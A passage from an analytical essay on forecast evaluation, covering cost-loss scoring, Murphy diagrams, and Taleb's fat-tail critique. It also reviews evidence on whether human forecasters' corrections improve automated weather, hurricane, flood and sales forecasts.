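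This works only if the probabilities are reliable. CAWCR adds that users have to choose their thresholds from past performance, so they may gain less than a relative-value curve shows if conditions change or the past sample was small.

### Proper scores as averages over users

Every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of such expenses over all cost-loss ratios. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, credit this result to work by Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and by Schervish in 1989. It starts from the avoidable expense, or regret, of a user with cost-loss ratio *θ* who protects whenever the forecast probability *p* is above *θ*. With the loss set to 1, the regret is:

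- 1 − *θ* if the event occurs and the user did not protect, because the user lost 1 when protection would have cost *θ*
- *θ* if the user protected and nothing happened
- 0 otherwise.

Multiplying the regret by a weight *w*(*θ*) and adding it up over all ratios *θ* gives a proper score. The Brier score uses a weight of 2 at every ratio. If the event occurs, users with ratios above *p* failed to protect, and their total weighted regret is 2∫(1 − *θ*) d*θ* from *p* to 1, which is (1 − *p*)². If it does not occur, the total is 2∫*θ* d*θ* from 0 to *p*, which is *p*². The logarithmic score uses the weight 1/(*θ*(1 − *θ*)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. If the event occurs, its total is ∫d*θ*/*θ* from *p* to 1, which is −ln *p*.

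A correction therefore matters only to users whose decision it changes. Raising the chance of fog from 30% to 60% changes the decision of users whose cost-loss ratios are between 0.3 and 0.6. If fog forms, these users have protected in time, and their weighted savings of 0.33 equal the fall in the Brier penalty from 0.49 to 0.16.

The human who lowered a correct flood probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 misled only users with cost-loss ratios between those two numbers. Those ratios get 0.09% of the Brier score's weight, so the mistake barely changed the score. The logarithmic score gives ratios from 0.001 to 0.01 about as much total weight as ratios from 0.1 to 0.5. The Brier score gives the first range 0.9% of its weight and the second 40%.

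All the ratios in Richardson's list lie between 0.01 and 0.125. Less than 12% of the Brier score's weight falls in that range, and nearly all the rest falls on users with higher ratios. This weighting can have a large effect. For the European Centre's forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happened in about 2% of cases, the Brier skill score was 6%, while the skill score based on the hit rate and false alarm rate was 65%. The forecasts were very valuable to users with low ratios but of little value to most others. Richardson suggests treating the two scores as lower and upper bounds on the forecasts' value.

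The weights can also affect how many ensemble members a weather centre chooses to run. In an idealised study that Richardson describes, the Brier skill score improved little once an ensemble had more than 30–50 members. For an event with a base rate of 1%, a score weighted towards low cost-loss ratios kept improving up to several hundred members.

### Murphy diagrams and net benefit

A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average regret against the cost-loss ratio, so nobody has to choose the weights. Ehm and colleagues named it after Allan Murphy, who drew similar diagrams in 1977. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights.

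They used it to compare a statistical model with the economists in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters over 186 quarters. The economists gave the probability that the US economy would shrink in the current quarter. The model used only the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The economists had lower regret at every ratio, and the difference was statistically clear at low ratios. Part of their advantage came from news published during the quarter, so the comparison does not isolate their judgment.

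Such a clean result may be unusual. Ehm and colleagues also plotted curves for ten artificial forecasters, designed to resemble members of the public in an online forecasting survey, on 21 events. In only 3 of the 45 possible pairs was one forecaster at least as good as the other at every ratio. With so few events, some of the other pairs' curves probably crossed by chance.

Medical researchers draw a closely related plot, the decision curve, to judge tests and risk models. Its vertical axis is net benefit. With *a* hits and *b* false alarms in *n* cases, and a doctor who would treat at any probability above *t*, it is

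net benefit = *a*/*n* − (*b*/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The net benefit formula follows from the cost-loss model. Compared with never protecting, each hit saves *L* − *C* and each false alarm wastes *C*. Dividing the net savings by *L* − *C* and writing *t* for *C*/*L* gives the formula, so net benefit is measured in hits. At a threshold of 5%, Finley's 28 hits and 72 false alarms have a net benefit of 28 − 72/19, or 24.2, the same as 24.2 hits with no false alarms. The three-hit correction raises this to 26.8.

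The threshold for acting is often easier to discuss than the harm from each kind of error. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, and can say so without putting a number on the harm of an unnecessary biopsy or the benefit of finding a cancer.

### Losses with no typical size

The cost-loss model gives the event one fixed loss. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that this is seriously misleading for market crashes, wars and other events whose size has no obvious limit. He describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets on a fall. If the market had an 80% chance of rising 1% and a 20% chance of falling 8%, it would lose 0.8% on average, so betting on a fall would make sense even though a rise was more likely.

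Taleb's mathematical argument concerns the average loss when a loss exceeds a threshold *K*. For thin-tailed quantities, such as normally distributed ones, the ratio of this average to *K* approaches 1 as *K* increases, so multiplying *K* by the probability of exceeding it gives nearly the right expected loss. For fat-tailed quantities, the probability of exceeding *K* falls roughly as *K*^(−*α*), and this average is *K* × *α*/(*α* − 1). With *α* = 1.15, a value he uses in an illustration, it is 7.7 times *K*. He concludes that there is no "typical" disaster, and compares a yes-or-no forecast of a disaster to health insurance that pays the same sum to anyone who is "very ill".

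Taleb accepts that some real questions are yes-or-no, such as whether a candidate wins an election or a patient survives. But he holds that people who forecast such questions well may not handle open-ended losses well, and that under some distributions a good record could even be a bad sign. Fattening the tails of a distribution can lower the chance of passing a high threshold while raising the expected loss beyond it. This does not establish that people with good forecasting records actually manage risk badly. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes the Brier score as further from real-world variables than the scores in the M4 and M5 forecasting competitions, where entrants forecast quantities such as sales.

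The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on "superforecasting" uses tournaments of mostly yes-or-no questions to find and train people who give accurate probabilities. A 2022 paper by Taleb and two co-authors describes this research as an attempt to build "survival functions for tail assessments via sports-like tournaments", meaning estimates of the chance of exceeding each level of loss. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reject that description and argue that it is a mistake to treat better probability estimates and greater awareness of systemic risk as competing goals.

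An invented example shows how the two positions differ. Suppose storm damage in a region has a 1% chance of exceeding $10 million next year, and a barrier costing $300,000 a year would prevent all the damage from such storms.

| Tail of the damage | Average damage above $10 million | Expected annual loss | Build if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *α* = 3 | $15 million | $150,000 | 2% |
| *α* = 1.15 | $77 million | $770,000 | 0.4% |

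The barrier is worth building only in the second case. Two forecasters who both said 1% would get the same score on the yes-or-no question, whatever they thought about the tail, so Taleb is right that we could not use their records on this question to decide which of them to trust about the barrier.

But the probability still matters as much as the average damage, because the expected loss is the product of the two. A forecaster who said 0.1% would understate the expected loss tenfold in both cases, and in the second case would wrongly advise against building. Tetlock and colleagues are right that talking only about severity doesn't avoid the need to estimate the probability, since anyone who pays $300,000 to prevent damage averaging $77 million is treating the chance as at least 0.4%.

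The remaining disagreement is whether more yes-or-no questions could fill the gap. Forecasters could also give the chance of damage above $20 million, $100 million and so on, which would trace out the tail. Taleb objects that matching an open-ended loss exactly would take an infinite series of bets. How much this matters depends on *α*. If *α* is 3, storms causing over $1 billion in damage contribute only 0.01% of the expected loss in the table, and a few questions would be enough. If it is 1.15, they contribute half of the expected loss but would come only about once in 20,000 years, so no tournament could run long enough to score forecasts of them. A firm upper limit on the damage, such as the value of all the property in the region, would reduce the problem.

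### Are harm weights arbitrary?

People rarely agree on how much harm a missed tornado causes, so a score weighted by harm can seem subjective. People can also manipulate the score by choosing the cost-loss ratio after seeing the results. For example, someone could choose 0.05 to defend the one-hit correction to Finley's forecasts, or 0.2 to criticize it.

The usual reply is that an unweighted average sets weights too. An office that reports the percentage correct treats a missed tornado as no worse than a false alarm, though probably nobody there believes that. The Brier score weights all cost-loss ratios equally, including ones that few users may have. The reply correctly shows that no score is neutral, but it doesn't show that any particular weight is right. A standard score still has the advantage that nobody picked it to favour one side in the dispute at hand.

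Fixing the weights in advance is a better defence against manipulation. Ehm and colleagues quote Gneiting's 2011 advice that those who request forecasts should specify beforehand the score, or at least the quantity they want forecast. They also endorse Patton's stricter view that forecasters should know the exact score, as they do in contests on the data-science site Kaggle. Where costs are unknown, confidential or different for each user, as they are for a national weather service, Ehm and colleagues recommend Murphy diagrams.

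Often the exact weight doesn't matter. The three-hit correction is worth making at every cost-loss ratio below 0.3, so two people who put the ratio at 0.02 and 0.2 would agree that the colleague had helped.

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, proposes writing the user's tolerance for errors into the score. With *H* for the hit rate, *F* for the false alarm rate and a tolerance parameter *t* between 0 and 1, one version is

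score = *H* / (*tF* + 1 − *t*)

The score is almost the hit rate when *t* is near 0 and close to *H*/*F* when *t* is near 1, where it penalises false alarms heavily. One passage in the paper describes the effect of *t* the other way round, but the formula and the results are consistent with the description here. The base rate does not appear in the formula, and Nikolopoulos argues that this keeps the best warning threshold stable as events become rarer.

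He tested this on a model that predicted which borrowers would default. About 6.6% of them did, and he removed defaulters from the test data until they made up only 0.1% of it. The threshold that maximised the F1 score, which always ranks forecasts in the same order as the critical success index, ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. The thresholds that maximised the new score averaged between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on *t*, and moved over a much narrower range. Relative to their averages, however, they varied at least as much as the F1 thresholds.

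A lender with fixed costs would also want to move the threshold in this test. Nikolopoulos removed defaulters without changing the model's probabilities, so a 5% forecast no longer meant a 5% chance of default. At a base rate of 0.1%, a lender with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05 should act only on forecasts above about 79%. He acknowledges that fixed costs have this effect, but assumes that a miss costs more as the event becomes rarer, roughly in inverse proportion to the base rate. The Peirce score depends on the same doubtful assumption.

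Making the parameter explicit did not settle its value either. Nikolopoulos got a *t* of 0.56 from a past practice of flagging 5% of borrowers, 0.99 from a 3% limit on how many the lender could review, and 0.05 from an assumption that a missed default costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. With *t* at 0.05, the score's best threshold was about 1%. If the probabilities are reliable, those costs justify acting only above 1/21, or 4.8%. Acting at 1% means accepting 99 false alarms for one more hit. A lender who knows the costs would do better to use the cost-loss ratio directly.

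## What corrections have achieved in weather and flood forecasting

Records of rain, temperature, hurricane and flood forecasts allow a partial test of the common argument that human forecasters are worth keeping for unusual cases, where software has few past examples to learn from. The result depends heavily on the baseline, and most of the records compare an office's finished forecast with a model's, which doesn't isolate the effect of the forecaster's changes.

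### Rain forecasts and the strongest baseline

The most detailed older test comes from the Weather Prediction Center, a national forecast office in Maryland. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) scored the center's forecasts up to 2012. The forecasters drew contours of expected rainfall by hand, and software converted these into a grid of cells 32 km wide. In each cell, the forecast either reached 1 inch in 24 hours or did not, so the forecasts could be scored as yes-or-no warnings, using the threat score (also called the critical success index).

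Over two decades, the next-day forecasts scored 20–40% higher than the two main US models, the Global Forecast System and the North American Mesoscale model. From 2008 to 2012, they scored 5–15% higher than the European Centre's model. The Global Forecast System scored 0.25 in 2012, so a lead of 20–40% would mean a score of 0.30–0.35.

Part of this lead could have come from the forecasters having seen newer observations. They published at 1000 UTC, three hours after the European model's output arrived and five to seven hours after the US models'. But their lead over the Global Forecast System was about as large three days ahead as one, and a few extra hours of observations should matter less at three days.

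The models also predicted an inch of rain too rarely. A forecaster who noticed this could have raised the threat score just by enlarging the predicted rain areas. To remove this advantage, Novak and colleagues rescaled each forecast until its rainfall amounts had the same distribution as the observed amounts, so that forecasts could differ only in where they placed the rain. The forecasters still beat the Global Forecast System and the European model in 2011 and 2012.

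The forecasters did not beat an automated, bias-corrected ensemble that came out an hour before their own forecast. In 2012 their scores for an inch of rain were statistically indistinguishable from the ensemble's, both one and three days ahead. The ensemble combined many models' output, smoothing the rainfall where the models disagreed and keeping more detail where they agreed, and then corrected the amounts. It also involved some human judgment, because staff adjusted its settings about every six weeks in light of recent errors, rather than correcting each day's map.

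Extreme rain is one test of whether forecasters are most useful in unusual cases. At 3 inches in a day, their next-day forecasts beat the European model in both years and the Global Forecast System in 2012, but were again level with the ensemble, the strongest baseline. Three days ahead, they had no significant lead over any of the automated forecasts. Such heavy rain is rare, so two years of data may be too little to show a modest advantage.

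### Large changes to temperature forecasts

The same paper's best support for the claim comes from forecasts of daily high temperatures. In 2012, forecasters' small changes to automated temperatures reduced the error by about 5%. Their rare changes of more than 8°F were usually in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%.

The forecaster's dilemma does not affect this result because Novak and colleagues grouped the cases by the size of the forecaster's change, not by the weather that followed, so failed changes counted too. An 8-degree change reduces the absolute error only if the automated forecast was wrong by more than 4 degrees in that direction, and a needless change of this size can add as much as 8 degrees of error.

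However, grouping days by what the forecaster did leaves out those when the automated forecast was badly wrong and the forecaster changed little or nothing. The 15% therefore shows that large changes tended to help, but not how many of the large errors the forecasters corrected.

A forecaster who moved the forecast by the right amount on average would also achieve larger percentage gains from larger changes. Suppose the corrected forecasts have no bias and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6°F. Their mean absolute error would then be about 5% below the baseline's for changes of 2°F and 49% below it for changes of 9°F. Days that call for large changes are probably harder to forecast, but even with a standard deviation of 10°F, the improvement for 9°F changes would be about 28%. The observed improvement of 15% is well below both 28% and 49%, which suggests that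 the forecasters' largest changes were often in the right direction but too large.

The baseline used Model Output Statistics based on a single model, the Global Forecast System, and was also not the strongest available. Since 2004, the forecasters had produced their temperatures by choosing weights for several bias-corrected models and then editing the result. If the European model was 10 degrees colder than the baseline, a forecaster who gave that model most of the weight would have made a "large change", but a simple average of the models might have made one too.

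Novak and colleagues found that the bias-corrected mean of the European ensemble was significantly better than the human forecasts at five to seven days ahead. Their comparison covered most days of 2012, not just those with large changes. The decisive test would have compared the forecasters with the ensemble on the days when they departed furthest from it. Novak and colleagues called for more comparisons with better baselines, limited to the most critical weather.

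They warned against generalising from two weather elements and two recent years, and against treating accuracy as a forecaster's whole job. But they also asked whether human forecasts had already lost their superiority. Their results are now dated, because US offices are meant to start from the National Blend, which is much closer to the bias-corrected ensembles than to the weaker baselines.

### Hurricane tracks and the DeepMind model

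The National Hurricane Center's verification for 2025 is a more recent comparison that includes an AI model among the baselines. The table gives average track errors in nautical miles, from the same forecasts for both sources. A negative percentage means Google DeepMind's model had the smaller error.

| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Difference | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Difference |
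|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | −15% | 27.3 | 27.5 | +1% |
| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | −16% | 41.1 | 38.7 | −6% |
| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | −18% | 52.6 | 45.3 | −14% |
| 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | −2% | 77.8 | 56.7 | −27% |
| 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | +3% | 111.9 | 87.3 | −22% |

The error of DeepMind's model was 4% smaller than that of the official Atlantic forecasts at 12 hours, and 15–18% smaller from 24 to 72 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues describe the model as slightly better from 12 to 72 hours, which understates its lead from 24 hours onward. The five-day figures are less certain because they are based on only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific.

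These numbers do not fit a statement in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Hogsett called the official forecast "the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast" over many storms. This is a fair comparison with the older models. Over 2023–25, the best of them in the Atlantic, the European Centre's, had about 5% less skill than the official track forecasts at most lead times. But the official track forecasts did not surpass DeepMind's model in 2025.

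The forecasters could use DeepMind's model that season, so they could have reduced their average track error to match the model's by copying its forecasts. But they had no earlier season to judge it by, and the Center was still testing AI models as it began to use them, so relying on the model for public warnings would have been hard to justify.

By 2026 the forecasters had a season's evidence of how DeepMind's model performed. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. Over the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined, the model again had the smallest track errors of the publicly available guidance, and it beat the official forecast by as much as 30% at five days. A second good year makes it less likely that the first was luck, but these are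 mid-season figures. They also pool three regions, and in 2025 the model's advantage at five days was confined to the Pacific, so the 30% may not hold in the Atlantic.

Part of the gap may come from forecasters deliberately keeping their forecasts steady. When new guidance shifts a storm's track 60 miles west, a forecaster who moves the official track only 30 miles will have 30 miles more error than the guidance if the shift is real, but 30 miles less if the next run reverses it. Local 10 explains that the Center accepts some loss of accuracy in return for consistency, because officials can more easily plan an evacuation around a forecast that does not jump every six hours.

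Forecasts of Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in September 2026, illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and consistency. DeepMind's model had substantially lower track errors than the official forecast, but its forecasts of the closest approach jumped around at first, while the official forecasts moved steadily east. Franklin thought that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Average track error does not measure this benefit, but Cangialosi and colleagues measured consistency separately for 2023–25. They found the official four- and five-day forecasts more consistent than those of all five models they compared, which did not include DeepMind's.

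Average errors also do not show which forecasts avoid the worst misses. In both regions, the Center's mean track error was higher than its median at every lead time in 2021–25, because a few forecasts had much larger errors. To find out whether DeepMind's model has fewer such misses, the Center would need to compare its largest errors with the model's.

### Rapid intensification

The forecasters did better on storm strength. In the Atlantic in 2025, their average error was within a knot of DeepMind's at 24 to 96 hours, 1 knot smaller at 12 hours and 1.5 knots smaller at 120. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts' errors were 7–21% smaller than DeepMind's at every lead time. In the 2026 figures, DeepMind's model and the official forecast were again about level on strength, and the best guidance was a consensus that corrects its member models for their recent biases.

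Rapid intensification is the unusual case that matters most here, because a storm that strengthens suddenly can leave people on the coast little time to prepare. Cangialosi and colleagues examined cases from 2023–25 in which it was occurring or forecast. In the Atlantic, the official forecasts had smaller errors than the models at nearly every lead time. For storms that underwent rapid intensification, they also had a higher hit rate and critical success index than the models.

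This comparison almost certainly excludes DeepMind's model. The report's text does not list the models, but it says the Center compares models only on identical sets of forecasts. DeepMind's model became available partway through the 2025 season, so including it would have meant discarding 2023 and 2024. The result is therefore evidence that forecasters improved on the older guidance, but not that they can beat the newest AI model when a storm strengthens rapidly.

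Selecting storms that intensified also somewhat reduces the comparison's penalty for predicting strengthening too often. If rapid intensification followed 10% of all forecasts, but 25% of those for storms that intensified rapidly at some point, a forecaster who predicted it every time would have a critical success index of 10% over all storms and 25% over the selected ones, because the selection drops false alarms for storms that never intensified rapidly. Jerry in 2025, which failed to strengthen as the Center had predicted, is one storm that could drop out in this way.

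The comparison of average errors is safer, since it includes cases in which someone forecast rapid intensification that did not happen. But a forecaster could still lower the average by adding a few knots to every forecast while staying just below the 30-knot threshold. This would reduce the error whenever a storm intensified rapidly, and many of the cases in which the extra knots increased the error would not count.

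The forecasters do not seem to have won in this way. Across all Atlantic storms in 2023–25, the official intensity forecasts had skill close to or above that of the best models, so success with rapid intensification did not come at the expense of ordinary cases. The official forecasts were also not generally too strong. In 2025 they averaged at most 2 knots too high up to two days ahead, and 5 to 9 knots too low at four and five days. The selection therefore weakens the result only a little, and less than the absence of DeepMind's model does.

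The advantage was smaller in the eastern Pacific. In cases of rapid intensification there, the official forecasts were among the best up to 36 hours, but some consensus and regional hurricane models beat them at longer lead times, though the samples were small. One of the Center's largest failures of 2025 was also in this region, when the official forecasts underestimated how much Hurricane Erick would intensify before it reached southern Mexico.

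### Two flood studies with opposite results

Two recent studies comparing machine learning with official US river forecasts appear to contradict each other. Human forecasters produce the official forecasts by running a physics-based river model and adjusting it.

Tran, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* that the California Nevada River Forecast Center's forecasts consistently beat machine learning up to 96 hours ahead, both in general and for flood alerts. According to the magazine Eos, the comparison covered 50 locations from 2012 to 2022. Eos also reports that the machine learning models could do better at very short lead times before their accuracy declined, so "consistently" is a little too strong for the first few hours.

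*Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting* (McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared a neural network developed at the University of Minnesota with human forecasters. The forecasters were more accurate for the first 12–18 hours, and the network was significantly better after that. The university's press release, *AI model could revolutionize flood forecasting* (2026), claims "higher accuracy than current methods" but leaves this qualification out of its headline. On a small river that floods within hours of heavy rain, the first 12–18 hours of the forecast may matter most.

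| | California and Nevada | Minnesota network |
|---|---|---|
| Weather given to the machine | Observed weather | Imperfect rain forecast |
| Weather given to the human | Imperfect weather forecast | Same rain forecast as the machine |
| Machine did better | At some very short lead times | After 12–18 hours |
| Human did better | At most lead times up to 96 hours | For the first 12–18 hours |

The studies disagree about whether humans or automated forecasts did better, and about the lead times at which humans had an advantage. In California and Nevada, that advantage was clearest at longer lead times, while in the Minnesota study it was limited to the shortest ones.

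Differences in the weather inputs cannot explain this. Tran and colleagues gave the machine learning models the weather that actually occurred, which no forecaster could have known in advance, while the official forecasts relied on biased weather predictions. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Interpretable Operational Flood Forecasting*, an earlier version of the Minnesota paper by McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues, states that the human and the network used the same imperfect rain forecast. If better weather inputs had decided the outcome, the machines should have done better in California, not worse. The official forecasts' disadvantage makes the Californian result more impressive, but the Minnesota comparison better indicates what an office could achieve by switching to the network.

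The design of the machine learning models is a more likely explanation. A companion paper, *Hierarchically Disentangled Recurrent Network for Factorizing System Dynamics of Multi-scale Systems* (Ghosh, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), describes how the Minnesota network works. The network first uses past weather and river flow to estimate the current state of the catchment, the area that drains into the river. Separate parts of the network track fast, medium and slow changes, because soil moisture builds up over weeks and snow that falls in December can affect the river in April. A final part combines the estimated state with the weather forecast to predict the flow.

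This could explain the pattern in the Minnesota study. Forecasters adjust the physics-based model to match the latest river observations, which should help most in the first hours. The network's estimate of stored water and snow should matter more later. The models in the Californian study had the opposite pattern, as their forecasts were good at very short range but soon got worse. They may have relied on recent river levels and had a poorer estimate of the water stored in the catchment, though other faults could produce the same pattern.

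The choice of rivers may also have affected the results. Ghosh and colleagues tested the network on catchments in the region of the North Central River Forecast Center, which is based in Minnesota, and found it particularly effective in colder climates and where little of the rain reaches the river. If the comparison with human forecasters used similar rivers, the network was tested where it performs best. The human baselines also differed, and the forecasters in California may have had better models or more useful local knowledge than those in the Minnesota study.

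The choice of score could have widened the gap. Tran and colleagues scored flood alerts as well as general forecasts, and Eos reports that the official forecasts were generally better at predicting flood peaks. The Minnesota network was trained to minimise squared error, which can favour smooth forecasts that understate peaks. BestHub's *FHNN Flood Forecasting Beats Expert NWS Predictions After 12‑18 Hours*, a secondary summary of the Minnesota paper, says that human expertise still adds value just before the peak. A network could therefore have a smaller average error over several days while a human forecaster gives better warning of how high the water will rise.

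To help separate these explanations, researchers could run the Minnesota network at the 50 locations in California and Nevada, with the weather forecasts that the human forecasters had. If the network was more accurate than the forecasters there too, the weaker models in the original study would be the likely cause. If it was less accurate, the rivers or the skill of the local office would be more plausible causes.

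Even this would not measure the effect of the forecasters' corrections, because the main result in each study compares machine learning with a physics-based model and a human together. If the official forecast is more accurate, the physics-based model could be mostly responsible. Tran and colleagues credit the forecasters' expertise with keeping the forecasts reliable despite poor rainfall inputs, but showing this directly would require the model's forecasts before the forecasters changed them.

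Such records may be hard to obtain. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Community HydroAgent* that forecasters' adjustments to river models are so tacit and subjective that their effect is hard to evaluate rigorously. A forecaster may change the model's settings several times before issuing a forecast, which leaves no single automated forecast to use as the baseline.

Yang and colleagues' own experiment shows one way to avoid this problem, with a language model in place of the human. For each flood on the South Yamhill River in the United States, the language model compared current conditions with similar past floods and narrowed the likely range of the peak and the total volume. Software then used this range to choose settings for a conventional river model. Yang and colleagues ran the workflow with and without the language model's step. On a score where 1 is perfect, the median was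 0.662 without the step and 0.723–0.753 with it, depending on which of five language models they used. The step closed 18–27% of the gap between 0.662 and a perfect score. An office could test its forecasters in the same way by saving a run of the river model that no human had adjusted.

### Does automation erode forecasters' skill?

In 2003 the meteorologist Lance Bosart argued that as automation increases, forecasters may lose the ability to recognise when to depart from the automated forecast. If he is right, measurements of today's corrections could be a misleading guide to how useful forecasters will be after years of mostly watching the software.

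Eos distinguishes forecasters "in the loop", who routinely interpret and adjust the forecasts, from forecasters "over the loop", who supervise automated forecasts and intervene only if necessary. Working over the loop avoids many needless changes, but it gives forecasters less practice at the judgments they will need in an emergency.

Forecasters' lead over the automated forecast can shrink even if their skill has not eroded. If the automated error falls from 10 to 5 while the corrected error falls from 8 to 4.75, the skill score of the corrections drops from 20% to 5%. The forecasters may still spot errors as well as before, but the software now fixes most of the errors they used to catch. At the Weather Prediction Center, the forecasters' improvement over automated temperature forecasts shrank over 30 years, but the automated forecasts were getting better and the Center changed its baseline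 in 1998.

Novak and colleagues also describe some evidence in the other direction. The forecasters' lead over the European rainfall model nearly doubled in five years, even though the guidance they used was improving. From their own experience, Novak and colleagues attribute much of this to starting from the most skilful data and encouraging changes only when confidence was high. This suggests that better automation need not make forecasters worse. But it is weak evidence against Bosart, because the forecasters still drew rainfall maps by hand and there was no comparison group with less automation.

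A better test would give forecasters the same kinds of archived cases every few years, with automated forecasts from software that never changes. Better software then couldn't explain a falling score. The cases would need to include ordinary days as well as days when the automated forecast failed, since forecasters who knew that every forecast had failed would have an obvious reason to intervene.

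Bosart's claim remains unproven, but ignoring it could do harm. Yang and colleagues note that training a flood forecaster usually takes years of field experience, and that this expertise is hard to pass on to other people or institutions. An office that let the skill lapse could not quickly rebuild it after finding that its software handled a kind of flood badly. Novak and colleagues recommend keeping forecasters involved in the routine work, training them in the weaknesses of the best guidance, and promptly showing them how their changes compare with it.

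## What corrections have achieved in sales forecasting

Companies often keep records that the flood studies lacked: the statistical forecast for each item, the planner's corrected figure and the item's actual sales. Researchers can therefore measure the corrections themselves. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes how planners made corrections at a drug company, a food maker, a maker of household cleaning products and a retailer. At the start of each week or month, software extrapolated every item's past sales. Staff from forecasting, marketing, sales and production then reviewed these forecasts, using promotion plans, weather forecasts and customer information, and agreed on final figures.

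Some corrections are unavoidable, such as those for promotions, but planners at the three manufacturers changed most of the forecasts:

| Company | Forecasts | Items | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 5,165 | 213 | 63% |
| Food | 2,360 | 296 | 92% |
| Household products | 2,803 | 244 | 61% |
| Retailer (two product groups) | 55,740 | 783 | 14% and 8% |

Planners at these companies changed 19% of the 66,068 forecasts overall, because the retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 to make each week and left most of them unchanged. The average of 75% that Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* can therefore only apply to the manufacturers.

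At the manufacturers, the median upward correction was 20% of the statistical forecast and the median downward correction was 14%. The means were 58% and 22%. A few very large upward corrections raised the upward mean, while downward corrections cannot exceed 100% of the forecast.

### Size and direction at the four companies

The manufacturers' corrections lowered the mean absolute percentage error by only 3.6 percentage points. When Fildes and Goodwin split one manufacturer's corrections into four groups by size, the larger ones tended to help more, and downward ones helped much more than upward ones. Fildes and Goodwin describe this pattern as typical of all three manufacturers. Small corrections made little difference and sometimes made the forecasts worse.

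The researchers suggest that planners tend to have a good reason for a large change because they risk a visible failure. Many of the small changes seemed meant to show that the planner was still doing the job. A consultant told the researchers that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then tire and accept the rest with little scrutiny. A correction of 5 units cannot change the absolute error by more than 5 units, so the main drawback of small corrections is the time they take. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took up about 80 hours of managers' time.

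In more than a third of the manufacturers' upward corrections, the planner raised a forecast that was already too high. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found that downward corrections were in the wrong direction less often, and they attributed the difference to optimism. According to Fildes and Goodwin, avoiding half of the wrong increases would have improved the percentage error by 7 points. Banning all upward corrections would have increased the 3.6-point gain to more than 20 points.

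Part of that contrast comes from using percentage errors, which have no upper limit when a forecast is too high but can't exceed 100% when it is too low. If an item sells 20 units, lowering the forecast from 100 to 70 cuts the error from 400% to 250%. If an item sells 100 units, raising the forecast from 20 to 50 cuts the error from 80% to 50%. Both corrections remove 30 units of error, but the downward one reduces the percentage error by five times as much. The number of corrections in the wrong direction doesn't depend on percentages, so it is better evidence of optimism than the 20 points. A ban would also leave companies short of stock during promotions, and Fildes and Goodwin accept that it would be unrealistic for most companies.

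### Forecasts that were really stock levels

The retailer's upward corrections raised the mean percentage error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. But the forecasters were often estimating a level that demand would rarely exceed, so that the shops would not run out of stock.

It can be sensible to estimate how much to stock rather than average demand. Suppose demand for an item is normally distributed with a mean of 500 units and a standard deviation of 40, and each unit short costs the shop nine times as much as each unit left over. Raising the forecast from 500 to 550 increases the mean absolute error from 32 to 54 units. But if the shop stocks the forecast amount, the change reduces its expected cost from 160 to 70 times the cost of one leftover unit.

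The retailer's forecasters, however, had never worked out what risk of running out of stock was acceptable or checked whether they were overstocking. Other managers could also mistake the forecasters' figures for expected sales. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely demand first and allowing for costs afterwards.

In *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) cite evidence that forecasters add this kind of safety margin even when told not to. In their own laboratory experiment, 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, made sales forecasts for items with different in-stock targets. They were more inclined to forecast too high during promotions when the target was high. Some of the apparent optimism in company records may therefore be a deliberate or half-deliberate margin against running out.

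### 147,000 forecasts from six studies

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) applied the same method of analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. They found that corrections typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only slightly more than half of the items.

This is a little better than chance. A random correction is as likely to go in the right direction as the wrong one, but some corrections in the right direction overshoot so far that the error grows. Random corrections would therefore improve fewer than half of the items.

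The share of items that improved also doesn't show how much the error changed on each one. If all items started with equal errors, and corrections lowered the error by 10% on 55% of them and raised it by 20% on the rest, most items would improve but the average error would rise by 3.5%.

Results varied widely between companies. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing a 2023 version of the study, report improvements of 37.5–77.5% in bias and 16.5–84.4% in forecast value added across the datasets. These are probably the shares of items that improved, since it is hard to believe that planners removed 84% of the error in any dataset. If so, planners made most forecasts less accurate in the worst dataset and more accurate in the best. A company therefore can't tell from the overall average whether its own planners improve most forecasts or make them worse.

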